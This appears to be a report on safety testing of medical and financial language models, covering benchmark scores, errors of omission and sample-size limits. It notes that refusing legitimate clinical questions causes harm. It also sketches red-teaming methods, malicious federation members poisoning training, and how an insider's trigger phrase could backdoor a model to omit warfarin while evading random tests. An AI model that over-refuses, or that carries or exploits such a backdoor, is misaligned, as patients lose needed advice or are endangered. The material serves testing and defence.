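Exam questions no longer distinguish the best medical models from each other. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA. Sherpa.ai's best federated model scored 71.4% on the same test.

OpenAI's HealthBench grades free-form answers instead. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

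*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and compares medical benchmarks, ran eight models on HealthBench and left it out of its November 2026 index because the scores did too little to distinguish the models. The project kept HealthBench Professional, a harder successor with 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI chose these from 15,079 conversations, and they cover 26 specialties. At least three physicians worked on each set of criteria, according to a summary on the benchmark site Wizwand, and in about a third of the tasks a physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail.

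OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers to all 525 tasks, with unlimited time and access to the web. They scored 43.7 out of 100, while the best published score for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians was 59.0. *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also supplies the test. A score of 59 does not mean that 41% of answers in a clinic would be wrong, because OpenAI deliberately selected tasks that were difficult for its recent models.

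*InclusionMed* ranked 22 recent models and broke down the scores of the top ten by the kind of expertise each task required. The table shows five of those ten models and the median for all ten.

| Model | Patient communication | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
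| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of ten | 69.1 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models scored highest on patient communication. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on communication but 22.5 points lower on safety and ethics, so a hospital that judged these models by how well they communicate with patients would learn little about their safety. The low scores for calculation are also worrying, because working out a dose often takes arithmetic.

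HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' questions, and *InclusionMed* found no suitable test for its index that was mainly about helping patients. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that earlier safety tests of medical models were largely general, and they introduce a smaller test focused on patients, PatientSafetyBench. It has 466 short questions in five categories: dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination.

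*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of language models as judges, cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of 222 patient questions. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of the questions.

MedSafetyBench is closer to AdvBench. Complying with its requests would break the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, so the safe response is usually to decline. Han, Kumar and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2024, found that publicly available medical models fell short of those principles and that fine-tuning on safe answers helped. A hospital could use it to test how a model responds to unethical medical requests that AdvBench leaves out. It would be little help in finding errors such as wrong doses in answers to legitimate questions.

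### NOHARM and errors of omission

An answer can be harmful because of what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that counts such omissions. The test is based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with different details but the same correct advice.

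For each case, language models suggested both good and bad actions a doctor might take. Physicians merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

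Two Gemini models then check which of these actions an answer recommends. They agreed with physicians at a κ of 0.804, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians agreed with one another at 0.784. The models' task is fairly easy because they only have to recognise actions whose harmfulness physicians have already decided, whereas MD-Judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

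The 2026 version of NOHARM covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The tools that look up sources made the fewest errors. A hospital that mainly wants safer advice might therefore gain more from adding a good search system than from joining a federation, although the study did not compare the two.

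Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing, and found that it risked severe harm in 37% of cases. A model that refused every request would get the same result on NOHARM, despite a perfect score on AdvBench.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in models that refuse well. It scores harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice, and higher scores are worse. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice. Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16, but it was also the judge, so its results deserve less weight.

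The NOHARM percentages do not estimate how many patients would be injured. Wu and colleagues say their grader is strict and often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases are also unusually puzzling, since a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist about them.

A doctor who checks the model's answer may not notice what is missing. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians six cases each. Those who could use AI wrote better plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

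Wu and colleagues have published 30% of NOHARM's cases and kept the rest private. As a check, they trained a rank-16 adapter for a small MedGemma model on the published cases, and it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. In a federation, any member's training data could include published test cases, by accident or to make the model look good, and the aggregator would not see them. A consortium should therefore use private cases for its final test.

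### Financial taxonomies and red-team tests

Researchers have done less of this work in finance. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), from Bloomberg, argues that general safety tools do not fully cover finance. It lists risks for investment management and capital markets, including disclosure of confidential information, financial misconduct and a lack of impartiality.

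The Bloomberg researchers collected examples by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour, and ran existing general-purpose guardrails on them. The guardrails missed most of the risks. This casts doubt on using a general judge such as MD-Judge to certify a bank's model, because such a judge does much the same job as those guardrails. The taxonomy is about investment firms, so a retail bank would have to add categories for matters such as overdraft fees and loan applications.

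Tests from 2025 and 2026 focus on attacks. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses software to generate attacks and adjusts the harm score for risk. The adjustment matters because a simple failure rate counts every failure equally. An assistant that responds to 5 of 100 attacks with a rude joke would have the same 5% failure rate as one that responds to 5 of them by explaining how to launder money.

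The same paper cites several related tests. *CNFinBench* (2025) covers safety and compliance. *Uncovering the Vulnerability of Large Language Models in the Financial Domain* (2025) studies requests whose risk is hidden, and *Red-Teaming Financial AI Agents* (2026) looks at market manipulation and attempts to evade regulation. All of these are closer to a bank's problems than AdvBench is. But a customer who gets unsuitable advice has usually asked an innocent question, unlike an attacker who asks for help manipulating a market.

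A financial model can also be red-teamed without anyone measuring financial harm. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) tested a family of finance models in nine categories, including coded or misspelled requests. It scored the answers with Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language. The finance models' scores ranged from 0.0113 to 0.0745, and the paper concludes that filtering the training data was not enough to make them safe. These scores are useful evidence about offensive language, but a polite recommendation to put a pension into one risky share would score close to zero.

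None of these financial tests has published ratings like NOHARM's, in which several experts judge how much harm each possible answer would cause. A bank could build a small test of this kind from complaints in which investigators found its advice unsuitable. The bank would describe the same customers' circumstances to the model and check whether the model repeats the mistake.

### Passing one test and failing the other

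The table uses invented examples to show how a test like AdvBench (third column) and a good test of medical or financial advice (last column) can give different results for the same answer.

| Request | Answer | Refusal test | Advice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks how often an arthritis patient should take methotrexate | Politely says every day, when the correct answer is once a week | No fault found | Severe error |
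| A customer asks where to keep $50,000 for a house purchase in six months | Recommends a fund that holds only technology shares | No fault found | Unsuitable |
| An emergency doctor asks how much paracetamol is toxic | Refuses | Counts as safe | Harmful omission |
| Someone asks for help forging payslips for a loan | Complies | Fails | May never ask |

Taking methotrexate daily can destroy a patient's bone marrow. In the second example, the customer would lose $10,000 if the shares fell by 20% before the purchase. Neither answer sounds dangerous, so a judge would need to know the right dose or the customer's plans to see the problem.

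In one NOHARM case, a bad answer looks reasonable. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with other drugs beforehand and close monitoring. Its instructions were careful and matched what the patient wanted, but Wu and colleagues use this response as their example of a weaker answer.

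The last row of the table is a reason to keep refusal tests. A model could give excellent medical advice and also help with fraud, and a test of only clinical cases would not detect the help with fraud. Hospitals and banks need both kinds of test, and a good result on one should not offset a bad result on the other.

### No federated study with a sector test

Three searches of arXiv, up to early December 2026, found no federated study that had used any of these medical or financial harm tests. These limited searches could have missed one, but the result fits what the field usually measures. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes medical benchmarks for diagnosis, question answering, understanding documents and following guidelines. Sherpa.ai's benchmark, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, used multiple-choice medical questions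 and financial text classification.

So nobody has shown that a federated defence stops a model from recommending wrong doses or unsuitable investments. The defences may help a little, since a member whose data are full of reckless advice might also send an unusual update. But *Safe-FedLLM* trained its classifier to recognise updates from openly harmful examples, and politely worded bad advice could produce quite different updates.

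The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could repeat an attack with three malicious members out of ten, have those members train on polite but wrong medical answers, and score the shared model on NOHARM as well as AdvBench. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* already uses HealthBench to measure a fine-tuned model's medical ability and PatientSafetyBench to measure its safety. A federated study could use both benchmarks in the same way.

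### How many clean cases are enough

Even the right test can be too small. Suppose a hospital tries a model on n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The table applies the rule to several numbers of cases.

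| Cases without a failure | Where the number comes from | Failure rate could still be |
|---:|---|---:|
| 100 | NOHARM's original cases | 3% |
| 466 | PatientSafetyBench | 0.64% |
| 520 | AdvBench | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | Needed for a limit of 0.1% | 0.1% |

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. At that rate, the bank assistant in the earlier example, which drafts 10,000 answers a day, would give ten harmful ones daily. If even one test case fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 4,700 cases to keep it below 0.1%.

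The cases have to be independent. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but 11 of them come from each original case, and a model that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong too. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions (ρ) at 0.5 to 0.85. A standard formula converts N tasks in groups of m into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183

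With a correlation of 0.85, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 116 independent tasks. A model with no severe errors on all 1,100 could still have a true rate of about 1.6% to 2.6%. The best system that Wu and colleagues tested had a rate of 2.9%, so no model has come close to the point where this limit would matter, though it will matter as models improve.

The calculation also applies only to cases like those in the test. AdvBench's 520 requests are not a random sample of what nurses ask, so a model that refused all of them could still give wrong doses at any rate.

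One advantage of a federation is that its members can combine test results without moving any records. Four hospitals could each test the shared model on 750 of their own recent cases and send the aggregator only the number of failures, for a total of 3,000 cases, though they would have to trust one another's counts. If a doctor spent five minutes on each case, the work would take 250 hours. The hospitals would have to repeat at least part of it after every retraining, because clean results for the old model do not carry over to the new one.

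### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah shows what these numbers mean in practice, although it does not involve federated training. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions after they are made. After that, they check a weekly sample.

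If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the true rate of bad ones could still be 3%. An AI that made a mistake for one patient in 100 would write 100 prescriptions without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). After 500 correct prescriptions, the true rate could still be 0.6%. To show a rate below 0.1%, doctors would have to check about 3,000 prescriptions and find them all correct.

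These limits assume that the doctors notice every mistake. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 100 clean cases rises from 3% to about 3.7%. The first stage protects those 100 patients, because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them. From the 101st patient on, the review can find a mistake only after the AI has made it.

Reviewers can also find no errors overall and still miss a problem in a small group. Suppose five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI handles all five correctly. The 3/n rule is too rough for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the error rate for pregnant patients. The reviewers would need to seek out such patients.

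None of this makes the pilot reckless, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and most mistakes with those should do limited harm. A 3% limit may be acceptable for such treatments, but it would be unacceptable for warfarin.

Utah also has an earlier pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking the first 250 can lower the limit for one class to 1.2%. Reaching 3,000 checked renewals with a 10% sample would take another 27,500 renewals in that class, which might happen quickly for a common drug but never for a rare one.

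### Why random tests cannot rule out a backdoor

The 3/n rule works because test cases and real cases come from the same source. With a backdoor, they may not, because an insider chooses when the trigger appears. Suppose that in the earlier example, the phrase that makes the model omit warfarin appears in one in a million ordinary notes. The chance that 3,000 random notes include the phrase is about 0.3%, so the hospital would almost certainly find no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That would be true for ordinary notes, but an employee who knows the phrase can type it into any patient's record, and for those patients the failure rate could be close to 100%.

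More random cases hardly help. The hospital would need about three million for a 95% chance of including the phrase even once, and the insider could have picked a rarer phrase.

Trying every possible trigger is no better. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a computer would need 29 days to test them all at 1,000 a second. Three-word phrases would take almost 4,000 years. The hospital would also have to put each phrase in the right kind of note, because a trigger that removes warfarin has no effect on the record of a patient who does not take it.

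Testers can find backdoors that a random sample would miss by varying the details an insider could control. A bank could change the payment reference, the customer's name and the wording of standard letters, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's decision changes. A hospital could do the same with templates and copied paragraphs. Any change in the answer would be suspicious, because none of these details should affect a fraud score or a drug list. If the answer never changes, the test has still covered only the phrases the testers tried.
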